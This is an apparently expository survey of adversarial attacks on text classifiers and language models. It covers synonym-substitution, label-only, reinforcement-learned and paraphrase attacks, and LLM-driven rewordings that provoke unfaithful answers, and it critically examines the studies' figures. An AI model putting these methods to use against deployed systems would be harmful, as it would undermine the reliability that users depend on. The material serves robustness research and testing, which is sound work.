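BERT-Attack is clearly more efficient than TextFooler, but it lowers classifier accuracy only slightly more on reviews, and TextFooler does better on SNLI. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that very short sentences give BERT too little context.

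Some of Li, Ma and colleagues' examples are convincing, such as a hostile film review that BERT classified as positive after "story" was replaced with "plot". But a word that fits the context need not have the same meaning, and BERT readily suggests opposites. BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove known opposites for sentiment tasks, but Li, Ma and colleagues concede that some replacements are still antonyms or unrelated words. When people labelled samples of the texts, their accuracy fell from 91% on the original film reviews to 85% on the altered ones, and from 90% to 70% on MultiNLI, an inference test with more varied sentences than SNLI. Because human accuracy also fell by 20 points on MultiNLI, BERT's low accuracy there cannot be due entirely to weaknesses in the classifier.

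### Finding the important words with fewer queries

TextFooler and BERT-Attack both begin by testing every word, which takes more than 200 queries on a long review before they replace anything. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) describes a binary search that uses fewer queries. The attacker splits the text into two halves, deletes each in turn, and keeps the half whose deletion lowers the correct label's probability more. The attacker then repeats this on the kept half until one influential word remains, which takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries for a text of n words, or about 16 for 200 words.

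BinarySelect saves fewer queries when the attack has to change several words, because it must search again for each one, while TextFooler ranks all the words in the text once. BinarySelect can also overlook a word whose influence depends on text in the half it discarded. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, it used 32% fewer queries but was five percentage points less effective.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* combines the two approaches. Hybrid Select splits the text into a few parts, keeps splitting the most influential one, and switches to testing single words once that part is at most 10% of the text. One version first splits the text into sentences to avoid cutting one in half. Dynamic Select learns from a separate set of texts how many parts work best for each range of text lengths.

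All the attacks in this comparison take their synonyms from WordNet, so they differ only in how they find words to replace. The table gives the average number of queries in successful attacks on long film reviews. The hybrid is the sentence-based version followed by three-way splitting.

| Victim | Every word | BinarySelect | Hybrid | Words changed, every word | Words changed, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
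| DistilBERT | 425 | 484 | 362 | 7% | 9% |
| DeBERTa | 303 | 372 | 302 | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-2 | 593 | 652 | 443 | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-Neo | 462 | 583 | 445 | 8% | 11% |
| T5 | 412 | 480 | 368 | 8% | 11% |
| Llama 3 | 430 | 547 | 454 | 7% | 10% |

The study's headline saving of up to 25.82% in queries seems to be relative to BinarySelect, since its example is a drop from 484 to 362. Compared with testing every word, the hybrid saves 15% on DistilBERT and about 10% on average across the six models. It saves nothing on Llama 3, the newest of them, and it changes more words on most of the models. On all six models, BinarySelect needs more queries than testing every word, probably because these attacks had no limit on the number of words they could change.

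Llama 3 classified 92% of the reviews correctly before the attack. Replacing words with synonyms then made it misclassify 97–100% of those correctly classified reviews, whichever method chose the words. No one checked whether people would still give the altered reviews their original labels.

### Label-only attacks work backwards

All these methods need the victim model's probabilities to rank the words. Label-only attacks don't have them, so they replace many words at random until the model misclassifies the text, then undo as much of the change as they can while the answer stays wrong.

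Suppose random synonyms turn the earlier review into "The gags are weary but the troupe is adorable", and the classifier labels it negative. Restoring "jokes" and "tired" leaves the label negative, so both originals can stay. Restoring "cast" or "charming" makes the label positive again, so the attacker keeps "troupe" and "adorable". This produces the same adversarial example as before without using any probabilities. The attacker can also compute each version's similarity to the original without querying the classifier, which provides a score to improve even though the classifier returns only a label.

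In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) say they were the first to explore this kind of search for text. They replace up to 30% of the words at random, restore original words in order of how much similarity each one recovers, and then run a genetic search for better synonyms. The genetic search selects for similarity to the original text and rejects any version that the victim classifies correctly, whereas Alzantot and colleagues' search selects for a higher probability of the wrong label. The table gives results against BERT at each stage.

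| Stage | Words changed, long film reviews | Similarity | Words changed, SNLI | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 20.1% | 0.60 | 34.6% | 0.22 |
| After restoring originals | 6.0% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| After the genetic search | 3.1% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 0.45 |

BERT's accuracy on the long reviews fell to 1.1%, lower than under TextFooler, which had access to probabilities and changed twice as many words. On SNLI, accuracy fell to 5.2%, compared with 4.0% under TextFooler.

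Later methods mainly try to reduce the number of queries. Liu, Xu and colleagues present *SSPAttack*, which drops the genetic search, as a simpler alternative. For each word that is still changed, it samples a few synonyms and finds one, called an anchor, that keeps the victim's prediction wrong. It then searches the synonyms near the anchor, starting with those closest in meaning to the original word, and takes the first that still fools the victim.

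*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also improves the restoration step. Earlier attacks set the order of restoration once per round, but restoring one word changes how much restoring the others would help, so HQA-Attack recalculates the gain after every restoration. For the words it cannot restore, it finds a workable synonym among five random ones, tests five of that synonym's neighbours to find a direction in the embedding space that raises similarity, and picks a replacement in that direction.

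With a limit of 1,000 queries per text, HQA-Attack's examples for BERT on short film reviews had an average similarity to the originals of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for Maheshwary and colleagues' attack. People labelled 94.2% of the original reviews correctly, 87.4% of HQA-Attack's versions and 82.6% of the older attack's, so both attacks misled some readers or left them unsure.

All the label-only attacks in that comparison left BERT with the same accuracy, 1.0%, because they share one random start, and accuracy depends only on whether that start finds a text that fools the victim. The remaining queries make the text more similar to the original and cannot affect the success rate. In HQA-Attack's tests on a convolutional network, the start changed an average of 31% to 43% of the words, depending on the task, whereas the 2020 attack had a limit of 30%. This probably helps to explain why label-only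 attacks left BERT with only 1.3% accuracy on SNLI in these later experiments, down from 5.2% in the earlier ones.

Current research focuses on the quality of the final text. *LBA* (2026) defines the label-only task as finding the adversarial text that is most fluent and most similar to the original within a fixed number of queries.

### RL-ATTACK learns from the victim's responses

TextFooler and BERT-Attack each use the same list of candidate replacements for a given sentence, whatever model they attack. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the part of the attack that proposes replacements, using the victim model's probabilities as feedback.

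Their attacker is a copy of BERT in which only about 0.6 million of 109.5 million parameters can change. During training, it replaces words at random positions in a text x to produce x′, and receives the reward

r = P(correct label | x) − P(correct label | x′).

Reinforcement learning makes the replacements that earned high rewards more likely in future. Given a new text, the trained attacker ranks the words by deletion, as TextFooler does, and tries up to 40 replacements for each of the top three until the label changes.

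The table gives results for BERT on SNLI, where every attack changes only the hypothesis. The BERT-Attack row uses the accuracy reported in the BERT-Attack paper. Chen, Zhang and colleagues list that accuracy as 5.73%, the same figure they give for their untrained attacker, which may be a copying error.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left | Queries | Similarity | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
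| RL-ATTACK | Score | 2.03% | 13 | 0.65 | 5.1% |
| RL-ATTACK without training | Score | 5.73% | 18 | 0.60 | 6.0% |
| TextFooler | Score | 4.00% | 60 | 0.45 | 18.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Score | 7.4% | 16 | 0.40 | 12.4% |
| SSPAttack | Label-only | 1.30% | 1,000 | 0.54 | 15.9% |
| HQA-Attack | Label-only | 1.30% | 1,000 | 0.54 | 15.9% |
| TextHoaxer | Label-only | 1.30% | 1,000 | 0.39 | 16.6% |
| LeapAttack | Label-only | 1.30% | 1,000 | 0.35 | 19.9% |

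TextHoaxer and LeapAttack are label-only attacks from 2022 that estimate a direction of improvement in the embedding space. Their limit of 1,000 queries is a poor guide to how many they need to fool BERT, because they can keep improving a text long after it first fools the model.

On MultiNLI, RL-ATTACK reduces BERT's accuracy to less than 1%, compared with 8–10% for TextFooler and 2–3% for the label-only attacks. It uses 15 or 16 queries, not counting those made during training, when the attacker learns from the responses of the same BERT classifier that it later attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues consider the training queries cheap because they run the classifier themselves. An attacker facing a commercial service would have to pay for them or train on a substitute.

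RL-ATTACK's advantage in words changed is probably an artefact. An SNLI hypothesis has about eight words, so changing even one alters about 12% of it, and an average of 5.1% is hardly possible. The figure makes sense if RL-ATTACK's percentage includes the unchanged premise. The two sentences together average 26 words, and 5.1% of 26 is 1.3 words. TextFooler's 18.5% of eight words is about 1.5, so the two attacks seem to change almost the same number of words. If the similarity score also covers both sentences, the unchanged premise would raise that too.

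RL-ATTACK also has more freedom in what it may insert, because it has no grammar constraint and its replacements need not be synonyms. The method allows a second reward for similarity to the original, but the inference experiments set that reward's weight to zero. In one published success, the attack replaces the full stop after "people" with the letter g, and BERT's prediction for "Bin Ladin's agenda stood out among those peopleg" changes from entailment to neutral. A reader would take this for a typing error, so the example is probably valid, but it belongs with misspelling attacks rather than synonym replacements.

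Even the untrained attacker, with the same freedom, reduces BERT's accuracy to 5.73%, so training accounts for less than four points of the drop. The inference tests attack only BERT, a model from 2018.

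## Rewording by translation and by syntax: the first paraphrase attacks

Paraphrase attacks can change a sentence's grammar and word order as well as its words. Jia and Liang call paraphrase the direct counterpart of the invisible noise that attackers add to images, since both leave the meaning unchanged and so test for oversensitivity. They chose to add sentences instead, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and programs could not reliably find the edits that preserve it.

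In 2018, two research groups tackled this problem with back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back. The result usually differs in wording but keeps most of the meaning. One group used back-translated sentences to train a program that rewords a sentence into a chosen grammatical form. The other used translation models to search for the closest rewording that causes the victim model to make a mistake.

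### Choosing the grammatical form

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network (SCPN) that paraphrases a sentence into a given syntactic form. Its training data was ParaNMT-50M, which contains more than 50 million sentence pairs. Each pair consists of an English sentence, s₁, and a machine-generated English translation, s₂, of its Czech counterpart.

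They ran a parser, a program that analyses grammar, on both sentences. Its output, a parse, divides the sentence into nested phrases. For "She drove home." the parse is

(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.))

which stands for a sentence made up of a noun phrase (a pronoun), a verb phrase (a past-tense verb and a noun) and a full stop. If p₂ is the parse of s₂, each training example has the form

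(s₁, p₂) → s₂.

The network therefore learns to express the content of one sentence in the grammatical form of another. Iyyer and colleagues also trained it on the same pairs in reverse.

SCPN is an encoder-decoder: one part converts the input sentence into lists of numbers, and the other writes the paraphrase piece by piece. At each step t, the decoder computes

hₜ = LSTM(wₜ₋₁, aₜ, zₜ),

where wₜ₋₁ is the previous word, aₜ is a weighted summary of the input sentence and zₜ is a weighted summary of the target parse. The weights change at every step, so the decoder can draw on whichever part of the parse it is filling in.

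Writing a full parse for every target would be tedious, so the attacker supplies only a template, which is the top two levels of the parse. The template for "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. When SCPN received templates alone, it tended to lose the input's meaning and write short, formulaic sentences. Iyyer and colleagues therefore trained a second network to expand a template into a full parse suited to the input sentence.

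SCPN used the twenty most common templates in ParaNMT-50M. Many templates do not suit a given sentence, so a filter discards any output whose word-sequence overlap with the original is below 0.5 or whose embedding similarity to it is below 0.7. With one template, SCPN turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". With a template for questions, it produced "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?", which is not a paraphrase.

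### How many rewordings kept their meaning

Three crowdworkers rated each of 100 pairs that had passed the filter, all with a changed template.

| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN with full parses | 63.7% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| SCPN with templates | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Plain back-translation | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |

Controlling the syntax reduced quality only slightly, but nearly a fifth of the rewordings had lost the original meaning even after filtering. When SCPN worked from a template, its output also matched that template only 51.6% of the time.

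Iyyer and colleagues then attacked LSTM classifiers on two tasks, sentiment in sentences from film reviews and inference between short, simple sentences. In the inference task, they reworded only the first sentence of each pair. They gave SCPN ten templates, drawn at random from the twenty, and compared its outputs with the ten most probable outputs of plain back-translation. An example counted as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one rewording wrongly. To measure validity, they had crowdworkers label 100 successful rewordings from each system on each task.

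| Task | Source of rewordings | Broken | Valid | Broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Sentiment | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Inference | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Inference | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the first two percentages gives a rough estimate of the genuine errors. For SCPN, the estimate is about 32% of the sentiment examples and 26% of the inference examples, compared with 14% and 17% for back-translation. These figures allow ten attempts per example, so an attacker who could send only one rewording would do less well.

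In one fair success for the attack, the classifier recognised "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as negative but not the paraphrase "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Another success is more doubtful because SCPN dropped the words "moody" and "heartbreaking" from a favourable review.

Iyyer and colleagues retrained the classifiers after adding SCPN's rewordings of the training sentences to the training data. This made the classifiers harder to break and left accuracy on the ordinary tests almost unchanged. But they used the same templates for training and testing, and warn that the result shows robustness only to those templates. BiDAF's high score after training on AddSent had a similar weakness.

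In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) later ran SCPN with ten templates against stronger models, versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The attack succeeded on 65.4% of sentiment examples and 87.7% of MultiNLI examples, but the rates fell to 6.9% and 6.8% after the researchers filtered the results. They found similar drops for most of the other attacks they tested, and concluded that about 90% of adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead people.

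Their own breakdown supports a lower figure. Automatic filters first removed 60–80% of the examples for failing to fool other models or changing too many words, neither of which makes an example invalid. Of the examples that reached human annotators, about 30–40% failed because too few annotators agreed on a label, and another 20–30% because the agreed label differed from the original. That leaves 30–50% valid across all the attacks. This is still well below the 77% that Iyyer and colleagues found for SCPN, perhaps partly because Wang and colleagues required four of five annotators to agree.

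### Back-translation on its own

Plain back-translation needs no special training. Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019) used it in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* to test a system that handles requests about alarms and the weather. The system has to identify the user's intent, such as changing an alarm, and mark details such as the time and place. It got the intent and all the details right in 87.1% of ordinary requests.

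They translated the test requests into Czech or Spanish and back, and kept up to five versions of each. "Pause my current alarm", for example, became "suspend my current alarm". They then selected the versions that changed the system's predicted intent. People relabelled these and removed any that were meaningless or ambiguous. Relabelling mattered because the changed prediction was sometimes correct. A translation system may treat "cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm" as paraphrases, but they are different commands.

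The system got between 21.4% and 34.2% of the remaining back-translated requests right, depending on the language and translation system. These figures don't measure how often back-translation causes errors, since the researchers had picked requests on which the prediction changed. They are more useful for comparing defences. Adding training requests back-translated through Spanish raised accuracy on the Spanish test set from 21.4% to 41.5%, and on a Czech set made with the same company's translation system from 34.2% to 41.4%. Adding requests back-translated through Czech instead raised the same two scores to 32.0% and 50.7%. Training with either language improved accuracy on both sets, but more on the set in that language.

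Back-translation can also serve as a defence, because it may replace the words an attack depends on. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, applied it to film reviews altered by six character-level and word-level attacks on BERT. On average, over 66% of the adversarial examples stopped working after a round trip through at least one of Spanish, German and French. About half of TextFooler's examples survived any single language, so a defender who used only one would do less well. An attacker can also include the round trip in the search and keep only examples that survive it. Bhandari and Chen found that this guaranteed survival for the chosen languages but lost about 30% of the successes.

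### Searching close to the original

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, wanted to help developers find faults before releasing a model. They define a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA, as a rewording that keeps the meaning but changes the victim's prediction:

SEA(x, x′) = 1 if x and x′ mean the same and f(x) ≠ f(x′), and 0 otherwise.

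The attack uses translation models between English and both Portuguese and French to judge whether two sentences mean the same. The models translate the original sentence x into both languages, and P(x′|x) is the probability that translating back produces the paraphrase x′. This score favours paraphrases that are natural as well as close in meaning to x.

The raw probability is not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases divides its probability among them. Suppose that one sentence comes back unchanged with probability 0.02 and as a certain paraphrase with probability 0.01, while for another sentence the figures are 0.2 and 0.1. The second paraphrase has ten times the probability of the first but is no better relative to its original. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use the ratio

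S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)),

which is 0.5 in both of these invented cases. They count x′ as equivalent if S is at least 0.0008, a threshold they set from crowdworkers' judgements. A rewording can thus pass even if it is 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence.

The search generates likely paraphrases and tries them until the victim's prediction changes or the score drops below the threshold. It needs only the victim's predicted labels. One victim, a model that answers questions about images, correctly answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but answered "green" to "What colour is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?" It also answered "green" to "How color is tray?", which Ribeiro and colleagues reject as ungrammatical.

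They compared the search with crowdworkers, who had ten attempts to fool the victim with an equivalent sentence. Other crowdworkers judged the results. The search's highest-scoring candidate was a valid SEA 36% of the time for image questions and 26% for sentiment, about the same as the crowdworkers' own attempts (34% and 25%). The rates rose to 45% and 33% when people chose from the search's five best candidates, because the automatic score did not always rank a valid rewording first.

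### From single cases to replacement rules

A developer has no time to read thousands of individual failures, so Ribeiro and colleagues turned them into search-and-replace rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" fools the victim, the program proposes several rules of different breadth:

- What → Which
- What color → Which color
- What NOUN → Which NOUN

The program then discards any rule if fewer than 90% of the sentences it produces count as equivalent. This removes the first rule, which would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"

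From the remaining rules, the program picks a small set R that maximises

Σₓ max over r in R of [S(x, r(x)) × SEA(x, r(x))],

where r(x) is the sentence x after applying rule r. Each example counts once, however many rules break it. Suppose that rule A breaks questions 1, 2 and 3, rule B breaks questions 1 and 2, and rule C breaks only question 4. If the similarity scores are equal and there is room for two rules, the best choice is A and C, although B breaks more questions than C. Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large collections, so the program repeatedly adds the rule that contributes most. This method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

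Finally, people reject any rules that change the meaning. The table lists some of the published rules and the share of previously correct predictions that each one made wrong.

| Task | Rule | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (BiDAF) | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 1% |
| | What VERB → So what VERB | 2% |
| | ? → ?? | 3% |
| Visual question answering | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% |
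| | color → colour | 2.2% |
| | Where is → Where's, and similar | 2.1% |
| Sentiment (fastText) | is → was | 4% |
| | movie → film | 2% |
| | film → movie | 1% |

Some of these faults have an obvious source in the training data. The visual system's training questions never began with "Which", and its problem with "colour" probably comes from American spelling. Adding a second question mark to "How long is the Rhine?" changed BiDAF's answer from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000".

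Several of the rules are not strictly paraphrases. Doubling a question mark is an edit, and "movie → film" is synonym replacement. Changing "is" to "was" alters the meaning of a sentence, although a favourable review stays favourable. That rule is valid for testing sentiment analysis, where only the label has to stay the same, but it could change the right answer to a question about a date.

### Experts against the program

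Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules for each task. The participants could immediately see how many errors each rule caused. They then reviewed 20 of the program's rules and kept up to ten that preserved the meaning.

| | Visual question answering | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions flipped by experts' rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
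| Predictions flipped by the program's rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Predictions flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing the program's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

Human review was essential for the image questions. On average, the experts accepted 17.3 of the 20 sentiment rules but only 8.7 of the 20 image rules. They rejected more than half of the image rules as not equivalent, although these had passed the automatic check. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?"

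To fix the faults, Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted, four for images and sixteen for sentiment, and applied them to the training data. After retraining, the error rate on reworded examples fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for images and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment. Accuracy on ordinary examples changed no more than it would from retraining with a different random start. As in Iyyer and colleagues' experiment, training and testing used the same changes, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle other rewordings.

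### What each design can find

SCPN chooses the grammatical form of its rewordings before testing them on the victim model, so the victim's answers don't affect which rewordings it produces. Ribeiro and colleagues' search starts from the original sentence and tries close rewordings until the victim makes a mistake. Its successful rewordings differ from the originals by an average of 6.2 characters for questions about images and 9.0 for sentiment analysis, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for those written by people.

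The two methods therefore find different faults. SCPN mostly rearranges sentences and seldom swaps words, so it would probably miss the problem with "colour". Translation models tend to keep the original structure, so the search missed "What is the blue van's location?", which a crowdworker wrote in place of "Where is the blue van?" A developer can also see what to fix from Ribeiro and colleagues' rules, whereas a failure under an SCPN template may be due to the new structure or to words dropped during paraphrasing.

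Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, tried to measure how much feedback from the victim model helps an attack. They attacked BERT with paraphrases and, in principle, varied only the search.

| What the search uses | Success on news topics | Success on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, as with SCPN | 63.4% | 38.2% |
| Labels, as with SEAs | 68.1% | 42.9% |
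| Probabilities | 75.2% | 54.7% |

Some of the improvement may come from different paraphrases rather than from the feedback. The figures without feedback are identical to those that Moraffah and Liu report for SCPN, while the figures with probabilities match those for MAYA, an attack with its own paraphraser. The similarity measures were also automatic, so the table does not show how many of the successes were valid.

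The paraphrasers of the time limited both 2018 methods. Ribeiro and colleagues found translation models too inaccurate for anything longer than a sentence. Large language models can now write the paraphrases, and in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) such rewordings lowered two small models' accuracy on science questions by 6 to 10 points.

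## Questions and texts reworded by large language models

Large language models can write a fluent paraphrase of almost any text and check whether it keeps the original meaning. In 2018, attackers used translation systems or specially trained networks to paraphrase, and similarity scores or crowdworkers to check the meaning. Attackers now need little more than a prompt, and can reword a whole email as easily as a short question.

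Researchers use large language models to reword questions in two ways. In random rewording, a model paraphrases each question without using the victim's answers, so the change in the victim's score shows how much wording matters on average. In searched rewording, the attacker uses the answers of the victim, or of a stand-in, to find the most harmful paraphrases. The two methods can give very different results for the same victim. If every question has 20 natural phrasings and the victim fails on one of them, random rewording will give an error rate of 5%, while a thorough search will find a failure on every question.

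### Random rewording of benchmark questions

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge, common sense and reading. They left the answer options unchanged. They report a total of 53,966 questions, although their figures for the six tests add up to 52,966. They put the questions to 34 models, the strongest of which included Mistral Large, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini itself, all from 2024.

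Most models did worse on the paraphrases. For each test, Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of original and reworded questions and compared each model's scores on these with its score on the original wording. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, 28 models scored clearly higher on the original wording, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Mean accuracy across all the models and tests fell modestly, from about 0.59 on the original questions to 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrases, though these averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

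The models' rankings hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every test. The original wording is therefore usually enough to tell which of two models is better, but the scores are probably a little too high for users who phrase things differently.

On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of 70–85% of the questions. However, a model can also be consistent by ignoring the question and always picking the same option number, which would explain why four of the weakest models have identical scores on all six tests, all close to 25%. Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated (0.79) among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but negatively correlated (−0.51) among smaller models.

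The evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning is weak. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the number of different answers rose steadily as they added paraphrases, but adding a paraphrase can never reduce that number, and one that changed the meaning would raise it too. They also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments "in a natural way". The task in HellaSwag, one of the six tests, is to choose the best continuation of a passage, so completing the passage could spoil the question.

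*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* reports falls in accuracy of 6 to 10 points in a smaller experiment, with about 600 questions from ARC, a school science test. Two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each answered questions that the other had reworded. The largest fall in accuracy, from 0.84 to 0.74, was for Mistral on the easier questions.

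Rewording also corrected some of the models' wrong answers, so the fall in accuracy understates how many answers changed. If rewording spoils 12 answers in 100 and corrects four, accuracy falls by eight points although 16 answers changed. Some of the paraphrases added or omitted information. The automatic checks could not catch this because they tested only for properties such as a minimum length and some difference from the original.

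### RoParQ: questions on which the wording matters

Choi (2025) built the *RoParQ* test entirely from questions that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered inconsistently. Each question has three versions: the original, a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a paraphrase by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama answered each version eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Choi included a question if Llama was right all eight times on only one or two of the three versions.

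About 24% of the general-knowledge questions and 39% of the maths questions met this condition. Yet rewording barely changed Llama's average accuracy on general knowledge, which was 78.5% with the original wording, 77.0% with Gemini's and 79.2% with Claude's. The condition is strict, however, because one wrong answer in eight makes a version imperfect.

Choi measures consistency with a score called XParaCon:

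XParaCon = −log₂(average of σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three versions of a question. A score of 2 means an average spread of 25 percentage points, and each further point halves the spread. The score takes no account of whether the answers are right.

Choi then fine-tuned three small models to restate each question, write a paraphrase of it and check that the same option is still correct. The table shows the XParaCon scores converted back into average spreads.

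| Model | Questions | Accuracy before and after | Spread in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| | Maths | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| | Maths | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| | Maths | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

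Consistency improved in five of the six cases but fell for Mistral in maths, and Llama became less accurate in maths. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt rather than the training, because only the fine-tuned models were prompted to paraphrase the question before answering. Llama's large gain is also hard to interpret. Choi had picked questions on which Llama was unstable under the ordinary prompt, so almost any change of prompt would probably make it look more stable on them.

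Choi concludes that training can make small models as consistent as much larger ones, but the evidence is mixed. On general knowledge, the fine-tuned Llama still had a spread of 16.2 points, against 10.7 for the 70-billion-parameter version without fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B was more consistent in maths than the largest Llama model, but this was already true before it was fine-tuned.

### Searching for a harmful question

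Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, attacked models that answer questions from supplied documents. An intrinsic hallucination is an answer that the documents don't support. The attacker may reword the question but can't change the documents, so any change in the answer comes from the wording. As with Ribeiro and colleagues' semantically equivalent adversaries, the goal is to change the victim model's output while keeping the input's meaning, but here a language model judges whether the meaning is the same.

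The test of equivalence is that each question must entail the other:

Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) and Entail(q′ ⇒ q).

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also receives more specific criteria. The new question must not omit key information, add irrelevant information or assume extra knowledge, and it must have the same correct answer.

Two of the attacks need only the victim's written answers. The first adapts PAIR, the procedure behind CatAttack. An attacking model rewrites the question repeatedly and tries to maximise

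R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq),

where S_hall scores how unfaithful the victim's answer is, S_eq is 1 for an equivalent question and 0 otherwise, and λ is large enough to make any change of meaning costly. The second attack adapts SECA, an earlier method for multiple-choice questions. It generates several paraphrases, discards those that fail the equivalence check, and rewrites the ones that produced the worst answers, for up to 30 rounds.

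The table gives SECA's success rates, the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful.

| Model | Financial filings | General topics | Deliberately false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

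PAIR succeeded in 12–24% of cases on the first two tests and 35–50% on the third. Sharma and colleagues report using 100 questions per test, but every accuracy figure for these models is a multiple of 2%, which suggests they used 50. Differences of a few percentage points between models therefore mean little.

The rates are highest in the last column partly because the passages there contradict common knowledge, so a model that answers from what it has learned elsewhere is counted as unfaithful even if it is right. One passage describes a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils as not infectious. MiniMax repeated this when given the original question. After PAIR reworded the question to ask for a "specific, modern biological classification", MiniMax answered "transmissible cancer", which is true but contradicts the passage. The new wording encourages the model to use outside knowledge, so it's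 doubtful that the two questions are equivalent.

Other published examples vary in quality. In a convincing one, the passage reports that chickens in Wyoming became healthier after farmers removed the local hawks. Gemini correctly predicted less disease when asked what would happen next, but replied that it could not answer when asked for "the most probable subsequent event". In a weaker one, the attack replaced "the initial suspected cause" of an earthquake with "the leading theory". The passage names an initial suspected cause but says the cause was under debate, so there was some reason for MiniMax to decline the reworded question.

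Refusing to answer counts as a hallucination in both cases, even though the model invented nothing. Refusals and hedges accounted for about 23% of the failures under the two black-box attacks, and reasoning errors for 29–36%.

### Hallucination-R1: training the paraphraser

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write harmful paraphrases, so that the attacker doesn't have to search afresh for every question. They started with Qwen2.5-3B and used reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model earned a reward for paraphrases that kept the meaning and differed from one another. In the second, it also had to make another copy of Qwen2.5-3B answer wrongly:

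reward = R_consis + R_div + R_halluc if the answer is wrong, and 0 if it is right.

R_consis is 1 if the paraphrase keeps the meaning, R_div is higher for more varied paraphrases, and R_halluc is 1 or 2 depending on how wrong the answer is. A paraphrase that changes the meaning scores zero overall. DeepSeek-V3 judged both the meaning and the answers. Training used about 7,000 simple factual questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly.

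Yu and colleagues then tested the paraphraser on models not used in its training. They used only questions that the victim model had first answered correctly, and counted an error only if DeepSeek-V3 classified the paraphrase as equivalent. The table gives the share of questions on which a single paraphrase caused an error, and the share on which at least one of five did. SimpleQuestions contains questions about single facts, and TruthfulQA contains questions that target common misconceptions.

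| Victim | SimpleQuestions, one paraphrase | Worst of five | TruthfulQA, one paraphrase | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 73.7% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% | 48.4% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
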